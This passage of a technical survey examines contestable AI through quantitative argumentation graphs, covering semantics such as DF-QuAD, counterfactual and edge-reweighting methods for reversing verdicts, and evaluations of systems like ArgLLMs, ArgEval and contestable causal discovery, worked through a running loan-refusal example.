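Alfano and colleagues also object that quadratic energy considers only the difference in strength between the two sides, not how much evidence each has. An argument with a base score of 1 and two attackers at full strength ends up at 0.2. If a hundred more attackers and a hundred supporters are added, all at full strength, the score stays at 0.2, although the two sides are now almost even. Alfano and colleagues propose new semantics that reduce the effect of a given difference when there is a lot of evidence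 on both sides. They tested these on formal properties and synthetic graphs, so whether people would find the results fairer is still unknown.

Their paper also reports that a small debate about AI and employment scores 0.62, 0.41, 0.19 and 0.37 under four existing semantics, so only the first result is above 0.5. But the formula they give for the first, the MLP-based semantics, yields 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 0.35. All four semantics therefore agree on which side wins the debate, but differ on how clearly it wins.

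When Freedman and colleagues repeated their claim-checking experiments with quadratic energy, the accuracy was very similar, with DF-QuAD slightly ahead. Part of that comparison couldn't have shown a difference, because when a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter and one attacker, the stronger of the two decides the verdict under both semantics. The reported accuracies for that setup are identical. We can learn little from these experiments about graphs in which many arguments compete, where the choice of semantics matters most.

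### One argument, two paths

The proofs of both properties assume that the graph is a tree, in which each argument has only one path to the decision, but real evidence often bears on a decision in more than one way.

Suppose the bank notices a clause in the employer's letter requiring the applicant to pay back the cost of the training if she leaves her job within three years. The bank adds a new argument attacking the loan, "she may owe her employer money". The letter supports this argument, which has a base score of 0 because she would have nothing to repay if the training never happened. The letter now reaches the decision by two paths. The path through the objection about the career break contains two attacks, which makes the letter pro, while the path through the possible debt contains one attack, which makes it con.

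With the letter at 0.5, the objection about the break falls to 0.4 as before, but the debt argument rises from 0 to 0.5. DF-QuAD combines the two attacks:

1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = 0.45

The applicant then sends a signed contract to prove that the training took place, and the bank raises the letter's score to 0.9. The objection about the break almost disappears, at 0.08, while the debt argument reaches 0.9:

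1 − (1 − 0.08) × (1 − 0.9) = 0.908

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.908) = 0.346

Stronger evidence for her argument has left her worse off than before she sent the letter. The bank may be right, because a possible debt is relevant to a loan. But the guarantee that a pro argument can't hurt her case no longer applies, and an interface that still displayed that guarantee would mislead her.

One remedy is to enter the letter twice, once for each path. This makes the graph a tree again, and raising the score of the first copy can only help her. However, the copies could end up with different scores, and the bank could then believe the training happened when this counts against her and doubt it when it counts in her favour.

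Yin and colleagues limit their own result on base scores to arguments with a single path, and call an edge "multifold" if it leads into an argument with several onward paths. If the signed contract were a separate argument supporting the letter, the edge between them would be multifold. But they also prove that in any graph without loops, raising the weight of a direct attack on an argument never makes that argument stronger, and raising the weight of a direct support never makes it weaker. The applicant can therefore dispute the weight of an attack on the loan itself without worrying about the rest of the graph.

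A challenge can leave the bank with no verdict if it adds a record that creates a loop of attacks. If the employer's record and the tax office's record contradict each other, each attacks the other. When both have a base score of 1, DF-QuAD starts with both at 1, and each then reduces the other to 0. With both at 0, neither has an effective attacker, so both return to 1, and the calculation alternates forever.

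Potyka moves the strengths only part of the way at each step. With half-steps, both records go from 1 to 0.5 and stay there. He and Booth know of no graph on which the continuous version of this method fails to settle, but they haven't proved that none exists. A cruder solution is to damp the influence of every attack and support. This makes it easier to guarantee that the strengths settle, but it also makes decisions harder to change. In one of Potyka's examples, an argument at 0.9 has one attacker, also at 0.9. Ordinary quadratic energy reduces the argument to about 0.50, while a version damped by a factor of five reduces it only to about 0.87.

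### Accepting or rejecting arguments outright

Some systems use Dung's original framework, which has no scores. It rejects "grant the loan" as long as nothing attacks the objection about the career break. When the applicant adds her letter as an attack on that objection, the grounded semantics reinstates "grant the loan".

This time she doesn't need a score above 0.25, because any letter the bank admits to the graph is enough. The dispute is now about whether an argument belongs in the graph rather than what score it gets. But her success can be reversed just as easily. If the bank replies that the letter is unsigned and she has no answer, the letter is defeated, the objection holds again and the refusal is reinstated.

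Researchers have studied changes to these frameworks for longer than they have studied contestable AI. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014) examines what happens when someone adds a single argument. In 2010, Baumann and Brewka asked the reverse question of whether someone can change a framework so that a desired set of arguments becomes accepted, which they called enforcement. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) describes the aim as doing this while changing the framework as little as possible.

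Whether enforcement is possible depends on which changes to the framework are allowed. Suppose the applicant admits that her employment was not continuous but maintains that she should get the loan anyway. She wants the framework to accept both "employment was not continuous" and "grant the loan". The first attacks the second, and Dung's semantics never accept two arguments together if one attacks the other, so new evidence cannot get both accepted. The bank has to delete the attack, which means giving up its rule that a break counts against an applicant. Adding an argument can be enough to win a dispute about a fact, but an applicant who accepts the fact and disputes the rule needs the power to remove one of the bank's attacks.

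If the wanted arguments don't attack each other, and new arguments may attack old ones, enforcement is always possible in principle. A single new argument is enough if it attacks everything outside the wanted set and nothing attacks it. The grounded semantics accepts this argument in the first round and the wanted arguments in the second, because all their attackers have been defeated. In practice, the applicant has to find such an argument that is true and that the bank can't answer. If the rules prevent new arguments from attacking the bank's existing ones, nothing she adds will help.

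Researchers usually measure the size of a challenge by counting the changes it makes. If the bank has three separate objections and nothing yet attacks any of them, the applicant needs at least three new attacks, though one document might supply more than one. Baumann, Doutre and colleagues (2021) survey what is known about these minimum numbers and how hard they are to compute. For graphs with scores, other algorithms search for changes that would reverse a verdict. But counting treats all changes as equal, and correcting a wrong date is much easier to justify than abolishing a lending rule, so the smallest change that gets her the loan may not be one the bank should accept.

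Counting objections can also mislead when they share a premise. If "employment was not continuous" and "her pension contributions stopped" both depend on the same wrong date, correcting the date should defeat both. A framework that treats them as unrelated would leave the second in place until somebody noticed.

*Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) contrasts enforcement with stability. An argument is stable if no future change to the framework can alter whether it is accepted. If the bank could show that its refusal was stable under any evidence that might still arrive, the applicant would know that sending more documents couldn't change the outcome. If it wasn't stable, the bank would have a reason to ask her for the missing evidence before closing the case.

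## Can a system work out which changes would reverse its verdict?

So far, someone has had to think of each change to the loan graph and then calculate its effect. Given a graph and a verdict that somebody disputes, a program could instead search for new numbers that would produce the verdict they want.

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, call one version of this question the contestability problem. Given a graph, a topic argument and a desired strength, the task is to find a set of edge weights that gives the topic argument exactly that strength without changing the arguments, their base scores, or the attacks and supports between them.

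The researchers chose to change weights because, in their film recommender, weights represent a viewer's tastes. Weights also allow finer changes than base scores. In their example, the argument "Ben Affleck" supports the acting in *The Town* but attacks the writing, and a viewer may want to revise only its support for the acting.

A loan applicant, by contrast, often has new evidence, such as a letter from her employer, and this method can't add arguments. Bank policy also sets the weight of a career break, whereas a viewer is the authority on her own taste.

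### What reweighting can reach

If the attack on the loan has weight a and the support has weight s, the verdict on the original loan graph is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 × s − 0.8 × a)

It ranges from 0.1, when s is 0 and a is 1, to 0.8, when s is 1 and a is 0, so no reweighting can produce 0.9.

Yin and colleagues prove two theorems about this range. The first gives the ends of the range for any graph without loops. The topic argument's strength is highest when every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. It is lowest when the attacks on the topic argument have weight 1 and the supports for it have weight 0, while all other supports in the graph have weight 1 and all other attacks have weight 0, which makes the topic argument's attackers as strong as possible. The second theorem is that the topic argument can reach every strength between these two, because its strength changes continuously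 as the weights change.

Both theorems cover DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, but not graphs with loops, where the strengths may never settle. *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation* (Wang and Shen, 2026) proposes a semantics in which they always settle, which removes one obstacle to extending the theorems to these graphs.

Attainability is an easy condition to meet. If "grant the loan" starts at 0.5 and has even one supporter with a strength above 0, the top of the range is above 0.5. An applicant with a single point in her favour could therefore get the loan if the bank gave every objection a weight of 0.

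The range is more informative when it rules out an outcome. Suppose the bank had given "grant the loan" a starting score of 0.1 and scored the applicant's income at 0.4. The top of the range would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so she couldn't win by disputing how much anything should count. A regulator could use this calculation to check whether the challenges a bank permits could ever succeed.

### Following the gradient

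Even when the desired strength is known to be attainable, the program still has to find weights that produce it. Yin and colleagues calculate a gradient for each edge, which is the rate at which the topic argument's strength changes with that edge's weight. They call these gradients "gradient-based relation attribution explanations". In the loan graph, with both weights at 1, the gradient is −0.4 for the attack and 0.3 for the support. Lowering the attack's weight by 0.1 would therefore raise the topic argument's strength by 0.04.

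Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the topic argument's strength, and stop if it is within 0.01 of the target.
2. Increase each weight in turn by a tiny amount, recalculate the strength to estimate that edge's gradient, and put the weight back.
3. Change all the weights together, each by its gradient times a step size, without letting any go below 0 or above 1.

Suppose the target is 0.6 and the step size is 0.25. In the first round, the attack's weight falls from 1 to 0.9. The support's weight would rise, but it is already at its maximum. The verdict rises from 0.4 to 0.44. After five rounds, the attack's weight is 0.5 and the verdict reaches the target of 0.6.

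The result depends on the starting weights. If both had started at 0.5, the verdict would have been 0.45. To reach 0.6, the algorithm would have lowered the attack's weight to about 0.26 and raised the support's to about 0.68. Lowering the attack's weight alone, to 0.125, would also have worked. If an applicant had argued that career breaks are poor evidence, the algorithm would also have made her income count for more, which nobody had argued for.

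Gradients can also be misleading when an attack is saturated. For example, when the unpaid court judgment is in the graph at full strength, the career break objection has a gradient of 0. The judgment has a gradient of −0.1, so the algorithm starts by lowering the judgment's weight, and the career break begins to matter again. But if both objections were at full strength, both gradients would be 0 and the algorithm would be stuck. The researchers handle such cases by restarting from different weights.

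### A film rating that reweighting can't reach

The paper illustrates the contestability problem with a viewer who sees a film rated 0.827 and would prefer a rating of 0.3. Based on the paper's figures, this problem has no solution.

Acting and themes support the film, with strengths of 0.168 and 0.121, and writing attacks it with a strength of 0.020. The example uses a semantics based on neural networks. It starts with the log-odds of the film's base score, which are ln(x / (1 − x)) for a base score of x, then adds the weighted support, subtracts the weighted attack, and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1.

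The paper also gives the rating as 0.826, which has log-odds of 1.558. Even if acting and themes currently count in full and writing doesn't count at all, the most that reweighting could take away is

0.168 + 0.121 + 0.020 = 0.309

That leaves 1.249, which converts back to a rating of about 0.78. A rating of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.847, so the viewer needs the log-odds to fall by about 2.4, nearly eight times the fall available.

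The published gradients fit this reading of the semantics. Under this reading, the gradient for the edge from acting to the film should be 0.826 × 0.174 × 0.168 = 0.024, and the paper reports 0.02413. The same example appears in the 2025 version of the paper and the version presented at a conference in July 2026.

The mistake doesn't affect the theorems, and the first theorem exposes it. But the example does show a limit on this kind of challenge. The viewer can't change the film's own base score, which must be about 0.78 or higher. Even if she said she cared nothing for the acting or the themes, the system would still recommend the film.

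### How well does the search work?

The first experiment used random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size and roughly as many edges as arguments. The target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution existed for every graph. The algorithm reached the target every time under all three semantics tested, which included DF-QuAD and quadratic energy. The average runtime stayed below 1.5 seconds, and no graph needed more than four attempts.

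Some of these successes were automatic. Topic arguments had about two incoming edges on average, and the way the researchers generated the graphs implies that about 13% had none. No weight can affect a topic argument with no incoming edges, so its strength was already at the target.

Reaching the midpoint also doesn't necessarily reverse a verdict. On the loan graph, the midpoint is 0.45, and the bank would still refuse the loan at that value.

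The second experiment used denser graphs, arranged in layers like small neural networks. The largest had 65 arguments and up to 904 edges. The algorithm again succeeded every time, and only one graph needed a second attempt. The slowest group took 12.5 seconds on average. Most of the computation goes into testing the edges one at a time. The researchers note that backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in neural networks, could replace this step in graphs without loops.

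Yin and colleagues suggest that the method could help people debug a neural network by correcting its output for a particular case. But a network uses the same weights for every case, so changing them to give one applicant a loan might reverse the decisions about other people. The experiment didn't measure this.

### Changing the base scores

An earlier method changes only the base scores. In *CE-QArg*, Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024) define a counterfactual explanation for an argument graph as a set of base scores that would give the topic argument a desired strength. They distinguish three versions of the problem. The strong version requires exactly the desired strength. The approximate version allows the strength to go past it by a small margin. The weak version, which is all a loan applicant needs, only requires the strength to reach or cross it.

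Their example is another refused loan. "Grant the loan" starts at 0.5. A high salary supports it, with a base score of 0.3, but a high risk of layoffs attacks the salary argument at 0.7. A poor credit score attacks the loan at 0.6, and a record of late payments supports that objection at 0.4. Under DF-QuAD the salary argument falls to 0.09 and the credit objection rises to 0.76, so the verdict is

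0.5 + 0.5 × (0.09 − 0.76) = 0.165

This bank lends if the verdict is 0.5 or above. No change to just one base score would get the applicant her loan. Even if she proved that her credit score was fine and the bank reduced that argument's base score to 0, the late payments would keep the argument's strength at 0.4, and the verdict would be 0.345. She would have to defeat the late-payments argument too. Or she could persuade the bank both that her salary was very high and that her job was safe. This is useful to know before she spends a month correcting her credit record.

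Yin and colleagues prove that a solution always exists in a graph without loops, but the proof relies on what they call the trivial counterfactual, which sets the topic argument's base score to the wanted strength and every other base score to 0. In the loan example, the bank would approve the application by disregarding everything it knows about the applicant. If the topic argument's base score must stay the same, there may be no solution. The simplest case is a topic argument with no attackers or supporters.

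The search method, CE-QArg, is designed to keep changes small. It first uses the number of attacks on each argument's paths to the topic argument to work out whether raising that argument's base score would help or hurt. Some arguments help along one path and hurt along another, like the employer's letter that also revealed a possible debt. For these, the program tests the direction again in every round. It then moves all the base scores in small steps, which are larger for arguments closer to the topic argument and largest for the topic argument itself.

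This last choice produces odd results. Suppose the base score of the topic argument, "grant the loan", moves by 0.02 per round, and those of its direct attackers and supporters move by 0.01. After 18 rounds the verdict reaches 0.505 and the bank approves the loan. All five base scores have changed, but the largest change is to "grant the loan", which has gone from 0.5 to 0.86. The credit objection still has a strength of 0.60, compared with 0.19 for the salary argument. The verdict has changed mainly because the bank is now much more willing to lend, which the applicant could not reasonably ask for in a complaint.

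In tests on random graphs, some with more than 20,000 arguments, CE-QArg always ended within 0.1 of the desired strength. Taking larger steps near the topic argument greatly reduced the total change. In one set of trees, the total fell from 16.5 to 4.0 when the researchers added this feature to a basic version of the search. But neither the total change nor the number of changes reflects how easy each change is to justify.

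### Asking for an order instead of a number

*The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (Oren, Yun and colleagues, 2022) starts with a graph of attacks between arguments and a desired ranking of all the arguments, then looks for starting scores that would produce that ranking. The algorithm chooses a target strength for each argument and adjusts the starting scores one at a time until every argument reaches its target. The researchers couldn't prove that this always works.

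The same group soon replaced the search with a direct calculation, which is faster and guaranteed to find a solution for one class of semantics (Oren, Yun and colleagues, 2022, *Analytical Solutions for the Inverse Problem within Gradual Semantics*). *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory* (2024) solves the inverse problem for a whole family of semantics. These guarantees are a reason to be careful with argument graphs, because if someone who controls the starting scores can put the arguments in any order, the final order is no evidence that the scores were right.

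*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds a restriction that matters for contestation by letting the user specify which arguments may change. The user also specifies how certain arguments should be ranked. A strength change explanation is a set of new base scores, for the permitted arguments only, that produces this ranking. It is optimal if no other solution changes the base scores by a smaller total.

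A ranking requirement can also represent a threshold. In the loan example, the bank could add a dummy argument with a fixed strength of 0.5 and require "grant the loan" to rank at least as high. There is no solution if the applicant can dispute only her late payments, because removing them completely raises the verdict's strength only to 0.245, but there is one if she can also dispute the credit score.

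Kampik and colleagues prove that some requests are impossible to meet. If two arguments are in the wrong order, the order cannot be reversed when the permitted arguments include neither of them and have no path to either. Under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics, it also cannot be reversed when the two arguments have exactly the same attackers and supporters and their own base scores are fixed.

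A solution exists if the arguments to be ranked have no attackers or supporters and their own base scores may change. It also exists if those arguments have no paths to one another, their base scores may change, and changes elsewhere can reduce the strengths of all their attackers and supporters to 0. Like the trivial counterfactual, this second solution removes the influence of the evidence and sets the result directly.

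The researchers tested their search under DF-QuAD on 100 random layered graphs of each shape. The aim was to put the three or eight arguments in the last layer in a given order. The table gives the percentage of graphs on which the search succeeded.

| Arguments in each layer | Only the first layer may change | Only the middle layers may change | Everything may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 32, 16, 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
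| 8, 32, 16, 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

The last column is unsurprising, since a solution always exists when the program may change the outcomes' own scores. The program solved the one failure after more rounds. The column for the first layer is more worrying. If a lender built a graph like this, the first layer would probably contain the facts about the applicant, and she is most likely to have evidence about those.

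A solution may exist even where the search failed, because the program stopped after 100 rounds and can get stuck. But saturation probably explains much of the result. Each argument in the third layer has 32 or 64 arguments feeding into it, about half attackers and half supporters. Sixteen attackers at 0.5 have a combined force of more than 0.9999, and so do sixteen supporters, so the two sides cancel almost exactly. The argument therefore ends up very close to its own base score, whatever the facts in the first layer. A sparser graph, or a semantics that doesn't saturate, might do better. Ranking eight outcomes is also much harder than reversing a yes or no.

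### Changes without reasons

The main objection to all these methods is that they find changes that would produce a desired result without checking whether there is any reason to make them. Halving the weight of the career break would get the applicant her loan, but to contest the decision she also needs grounds for that change, such as evidence that people who take breaks repay their loans as often as anyone else. The methods do the same calculation whether or not she has such evidence.

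The output doesn't distinguish contestation from recourse. If CE-QArg lowers the score of the argument "poor credit score", this could mean that the bank has someone else's record and should correct it, or that the applicant should pay her bills on time for two years and apply again. The 2024 paper presents its explanations mostly as recourse, as guidance on how to improve one's chances of approval.

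A bank could also use the search against an applicant. Suppose her verdict is 0.55, from an objection at 0.5 and an income argument at 0.6. If the bank would rather not lend to her, it could lower the weight of her income from 1 to 0.8. The support would fall to 0.48 and the verdict to 0.49, and the refusal would look like an ordinary calculation. Yin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that someone could use their method to "covertly steer outcomes", and recommend ways of tracking and exposing such changes. Oren and colleagues list persuasion among the possible uses of the inverse problem.

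A challenger can use these methods to find where a good argument would matter, but not to produce the argument. Yin and colleagues prove that adding an edge with a weight of 0 changes nothing, so the bank could provisionally attach the applicant's letter to the graph this way and calculate its gradient before deciding whether to accept it. With a base score of 0.5, the letter has a gradient of 0.2 if it attacks "employment was not continuous", but only 0.1 if it directly supports the loan. The applicant would learn that she should use the letter to answer the objection, but she would still have to convince the bank that it was genuine.

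For this purpose, the program should search only among changes she might have grounds for. Strength change explanations make this possible for base scores by listing the arguments whose scores may change, and a similar list could limit which edge weights may change. Someone would have to draw up the list, and a bank that left its own policies off it would be deciding in advance that nobody could question them.

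The advice would also need to cover combinations of changes. In the court judgment example, the applicant has to answer both objections to get the loan, but a list of gradients would give the career break objection a score of 0, so she might reasonably ignore it. Yin and colleagues suggest user studies to learn which changes people find intuitive or acceptable, but their experiments, like those on CE-QArg and strength change explanations, used only randomly generated graphs.

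## What happened when working systems were contested?

Tests on random graphs can't show whether contesting a decision improves it, because a random graph has no right answer. But researchers have also built systems that check claims, recommend treatments and handle fraud reports. In some of these systems, they changed the reasoning and recorded the result.

### Correcting a single claim

Freedman and colleagues had a language model write and score arguments for and against a claim, a method they call argumentative large language models (ArgLLMs). In the smallest version, the claim has one supporting argument and one attacking argument. In the larger version, each of these arguments also has one argument supporting it and one attacking it.

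The team published an example of contestation using Mixtral, an open model from 2023. Mixtral gave a score of 0.9 to an argument against a true claim, and the system labelled the claim false. The argument contained a fallacy, so the researchers cut its score to 0.5, and the verdict changed to true.

In the smallest version, the claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and the stronger argument wins. Lowering the attacker's score from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore reverses the verdict whenever the supporter's score is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9. Here the researchers already knew that the claim was true, but the same change to a sound argument against a false claim would turn a right verdict into a wrong one.

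Using arguments slightly lowered accuracy. On 500 medical claims adapted from exam questions, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly and 83% of the time in the best ArgLLMs variant. In that variant, the model also scored the claim itself, and this score alone was right 82% of the time, so the arguments added one point. When each claim was instead given a starting score of 0.5, so that only the arguments affected the result, accuracy fell to 74%, or 76% with the larger graph.

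These models are now well out of date, and newer ones may write and score arguments much better. But the pattern is awkward for contestation, because the more accurate variant relied heavily on a score that no arguments supported. If the model scores a claim at 0.9, the verdict changes only when the attack exceeds the support by more than 0.44, so someone could make a clearly stronger case against the claim and still not change the decision.

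*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turned the method into a public website. A user enters a yes-or-no claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and an OpenAI model builds the graph. The user can then move a slider to change the score of a piece of evidence, or press a button to add an attacker or supporter. She can also upload PDFs for the model to draw on when writing arguments, or type new information into a chat, which the app turns into an argument.

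The paper doesn't list a button for deleting an argument, but under DF-QuAD, setting an argument's score to 0 has the same effect if it has no supporters. The chat is convenient, but it leaves the app to place the new information in the graph. An argument's position can determine whether it succeeds, as with the employer's letter, so a user who relies on the chat should check where the app put hers.

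She also chooses DF-QuAD, quadratic energy or Euler-based semantics before she starts. This choice can change the verdict too, so someone who dislikes the result could start again with a different semantics.

The designers limited graphs to two layers to avoid overloading people. But the largest setting allows four attackers and four supporters for every argument, so a graph can have 8 arguments in the first layer and 64 in the second, and few people would check all 72 scores.

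The app is a prototype for one user, who both makes the challenge and decides whether it succeeds. This is fine for someone examining a claim for her own purposes, but a bank is unlikely to let an applicant set her own scores. Each edit also applies only to the current claim, so if the model makes the same mistake about the next one, somebody has to correct it again.

### Editing the reasoning behind every case

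For global contestation, the arguments have to exist before any particular case arrives. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, built a system called ArgEval that works this way. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It has four steps:

1. Listing the options. A language model reads policy documents and lists the possible decisions. From extracts of four clinical guidelines, it compiled a list of 179 treatments and types of treatment. The researchers kept nine common ones, including surgery, two courses of radiotherapy and several drugs.
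2. Building a shared graph for each option. The model writes arguments for and against the treatment, scores them, and gives each one a condition. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a part of the brain with an essential function, such as speech, or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well someone copes with daily life.
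3. Reading the case. The model extracts the facts that the conditions mention from a description of the patient.
4. Computing the verdict. A program removes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, together with any arguments that attack or support it. DF-QuAD then computes a strength for each treatment from the arguments that remain.

An edit to a shared argument affects every later patient who meets its condition. If the bank in the loan example used such a system and lowered the score of "employment was not continuous", the change would help everyone who had ever taken a career break. If the bank accepts only that breaks for training are harmless, it could instead leave that score alone and add an attack on the argument, with the condition that the break was for training. Conditions therefore let the bank choose which applicants a correction affects, which an ordinary argument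 graph doesn't.

The test used 360 short patient descriptions, covering every combination of four ages, three results for a genetic marker, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. The researchers included sex as a distraction, since it shouldn't affect the treatment. They labelled each of the nine treatments for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which made 3,240 labels, using rules that an oncologist had informed and reviewed.

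The evaluation used label match, which is the share of treatments whose strength falls in the right range for the label, and ranking quality, which is how well the strengths order a patient's treatments, with 1 as a perfect score.

Label match is a lenient measure because the ranges overlap. "Recommended" covers 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" covers 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" covers 0 to 0.5. If the ranges include their endpoints, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match all 3,240 labels. Some treatments can get this score in practice, because in half the versions a treatment starts at 0.5 and stays there if no argument applies to the patient. A system that always gave 0.5 should be detectable from its ranking quality, so the two figures are best read together.

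The researchers tested 16 versions of ArgEval, and label match ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. The best version, built with the open model Qwen3-30B, scored 0.8818, compared with 0.8630 when they asked the same model directly. The versions that let the model score the treatment itself did badly, with none above 0.77, although scoring the claim had helped in ArgLLMs. The results probably differ because ArgEval sets this score before it uses any information about the patient, so a generally good treatment starts with an advantage even for someone who shouldn't have it.

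### What one patient's case changed

For their case study, Dejl and colleagues deliberately chose a middling version of ArgEval, built with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The patient was elderly and had a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. ArgEval correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy. But it ranked two unsuitable options, a longer course and surgery, above the drug temozolomide, which was reasonable.

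The two mistakes had different causes. The graph for the longer course already contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better with the shorter course, but four supporting arguments outweighed the two attacking arguments. The researchers raised the scores of the attacking arguments and lowered those of the supporting arguments until the treatment's score fell just below 0.5.

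The graph for surgery also contained the correct conditions for when surgery is unsuitable, but the language model had failed to infer that a tumour in the thalamus met them. The researchers reworded the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract, and it then extracted both correctly.

They ran the edited system on all 360 patients. The table compares it with two alternatives that use the same model. One asks the model directly, and the other, an adapted form of ArgLLMs, writes new arguments for each patient.

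| System | Label match | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 0.8775 | 0.9578 |
| Adapted ArgLLMs (variant with the best label match) | 0.8676 | 0.9629 |
| ArgEval before the edits | 0.8009 | 0.9654 |
| ArgEval after the edits | 0.8784 | 0.9775 |

The edits produced a net gain of about 250 labels out of 3,240, a large gain from one patient's case. This is the best published evidence that correcting a shared argument graph can improve other decisions. But the edited system beat the unaided model by only about three labels in label match, a difference that could easily disappear in a repeat experiment. Its lead in ranking quality is more convincing. It also took much less computation to run, since before the edits this version of ArgEval had generated about a tenth as much text as the model did when asked directly.

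The design of the test probably helped. Because the 360 patients cover every combination of a few characteristics, a third of them have a tumour in the thalamus and half are 75 or 85 years old. A correction prompted by one elderly patient with a thalamic tumour was therefore likely to apply to many others. Thalamic tumours are rare outside the test, so the same correction would help far fewer patients in a hospital.

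The researchers also chose the case, made the edits themselves and knew the correct labels. A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation doesn't have those labels, and her edits might correct one patient's recommendation but make another's worse. This may have happened in the researchers' own test too, but the paper gives only overall figures, so readers can't tell. The intended user is a clinician, so patients have no part in the process.

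Of the two corrections, only the new radiotherapy scores changed an argument graph. Rewording the instructions for reading a case fixed the surgery recommendation, and the new wording was based on a checkable fact about anatomy. The radiotherapy scores had a weaker basis. The researchers had a good medical reason for not wanting the longer course recommended, but they chose the numbers to produce that result, much as the search programs do.

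Dejl and colleagues define a method as globally contestable if contesting one case can make it perform better on others, by a measure chosen in advance. This definition works for brain tumours, where doctors broadly agree on what a good recommendation looks like. It would work less well for a loan applicant who objects to the bank's policy on career breaks, because she may also be disputing the bank's measure of a good decision.

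### Letting a program find the exception

In ArgEval, a person has to find the faulty argument and decide how to change it. In *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025), a program does this instead. The program first learns rules from examples of past decisions. When somebody contests a new decision, it revises the rules to give the result the challenger wants.

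Their example is another bank, which lends to employed people who have had no career breaks and counts any leave as a break. It refuses Jo, who has been on maternity leave, and Bob, who has been on another kind of leave. When Jo contests her refusal, the program first changes the leave rule to allow exceptions and enters Jo as one. It then searches for a general description that fits her and finds "maternity". Under the new rule, leave counts as a break unless it is maternity leave. Jo gets her loan, and so will later applicants in her position.

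This is close to what Leofante and colleagues wanted for their own applicant, and it uses one complaint to improve the rule for everyone. But Jo supplied only the result she wanted, and the program supplied the reason. It found a sensible one because her record mentioned maternity leave and Bob's didn't. If the records had also contained postcodes, the program might have made an exception for Jo's postcode. De Angelis and colleagues prove that a successful revision grants the challenger's request and remains consistent with the original examples, but not that the exception is fair.

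Bob is worse off than Jo. He can't contest his refusal at all, because it was one of the examples the program learned from, and the method treats those examples as correct. The researchers suggest that future versions could handle challenges that contradict earlier examples. This would matter a great deal in practice, since a program that learns from a bank's past decisions will also learn to repeat any mistakes in them.

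Tests of the method used six public datasets. In each, the program learned rules from 90% of the examples and then received ten more, one at a time. Revising the existing rules was always faster than relearning them from scratch. On a mushroom dataset, revision took at most 12 seconds, while relearning took roughly eight to ten minutes.

However, the "contestations" were labelled examples that the researchers drew at random, not challenges that anyone had made to a decision. In seven of the ten mushroom runs, revision took 0.3 seconds or less and the number of rules didn't change, presumably because the existing rules already gave the right answer. The researchers recorded the time and the number of rules, but not whether the revised rules made better decisions about new cases.

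### Contesting what a neural network has learned

A neural network has no readable rules to revise, so *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks* (Russo and Toni, 2023) extracts a causal graph from the network. The graph's arrows show which features the network treats as causes of others. An expert can delete an arrow that makes no sense. The program then sets the corresponding connections to zero and retrains the network, so it can no longer use that relationship directly.

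It may still use the relationship indirectly. If the employer that rejected Kenji deleted the arrow from race to the hiring decision but kept the arrows from race to neighbourhood and from neighbourhood to hiring, his race could still affect the result.

In one test, the network used census data to predict whether Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Its graph had arrows from income to age and sex, although a change in income cannot change either. The researchers deleted these and similar arrows, and the network remained just as accurate. With 20,000 training examples, it scored 0.86 before and after the deletions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

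The original network had scored only 0.76, but the improvement came from an earlier automatic step that removed weak arrows. Contestation made the graph more sensible without reducing accuracy, which was roughly what the researchers had hoped to show. However, they played the experts themselves and admitted that some of their assumptions were easy to dispute. They designed the method for technical specialists and noted that someone refused credit would often need a simpler explanation.

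*Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that handles disagreements about the evidence behind a causal graph. The system starts with statistical tests of whether variables are related. With limited data, some results contradict others. The system weights each result by the strength of its evidence and discards the set with the lowest total weight that leaves the rest consistent. A user who disagrees can insist on keeping a discarded result, and the system then finds the lowest-weight set of discards that allows this.

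On datasets with up to six variables, the program met all 742 requests to keep one result. The researchers had already proved that it can always meet such a request, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works.

Russo and colleagues guarantee that the program will act on a user's request, but somebody else has to check that the request is right. In their own example, the program had correctly drawn an arrow from education to occupation, using data on education, race, occupation and income. A user then insists on a false test result that the program had discarded, namely that education and occupation are unrelated among people with the same income. To keep that result, the program discards two others, one of them true, and has to remove the correct arrow. The total penalty for discarded results rises only from 2,040 to 2,070, so by the program's own measure the false version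 is almost as good.

### A system the public uses

The Dutch police have used argumentation software to help people report online shopping fraud since September 2019. They developed it with Utrecht University, so it is also independent of the Imperial group. *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, explains how it works.

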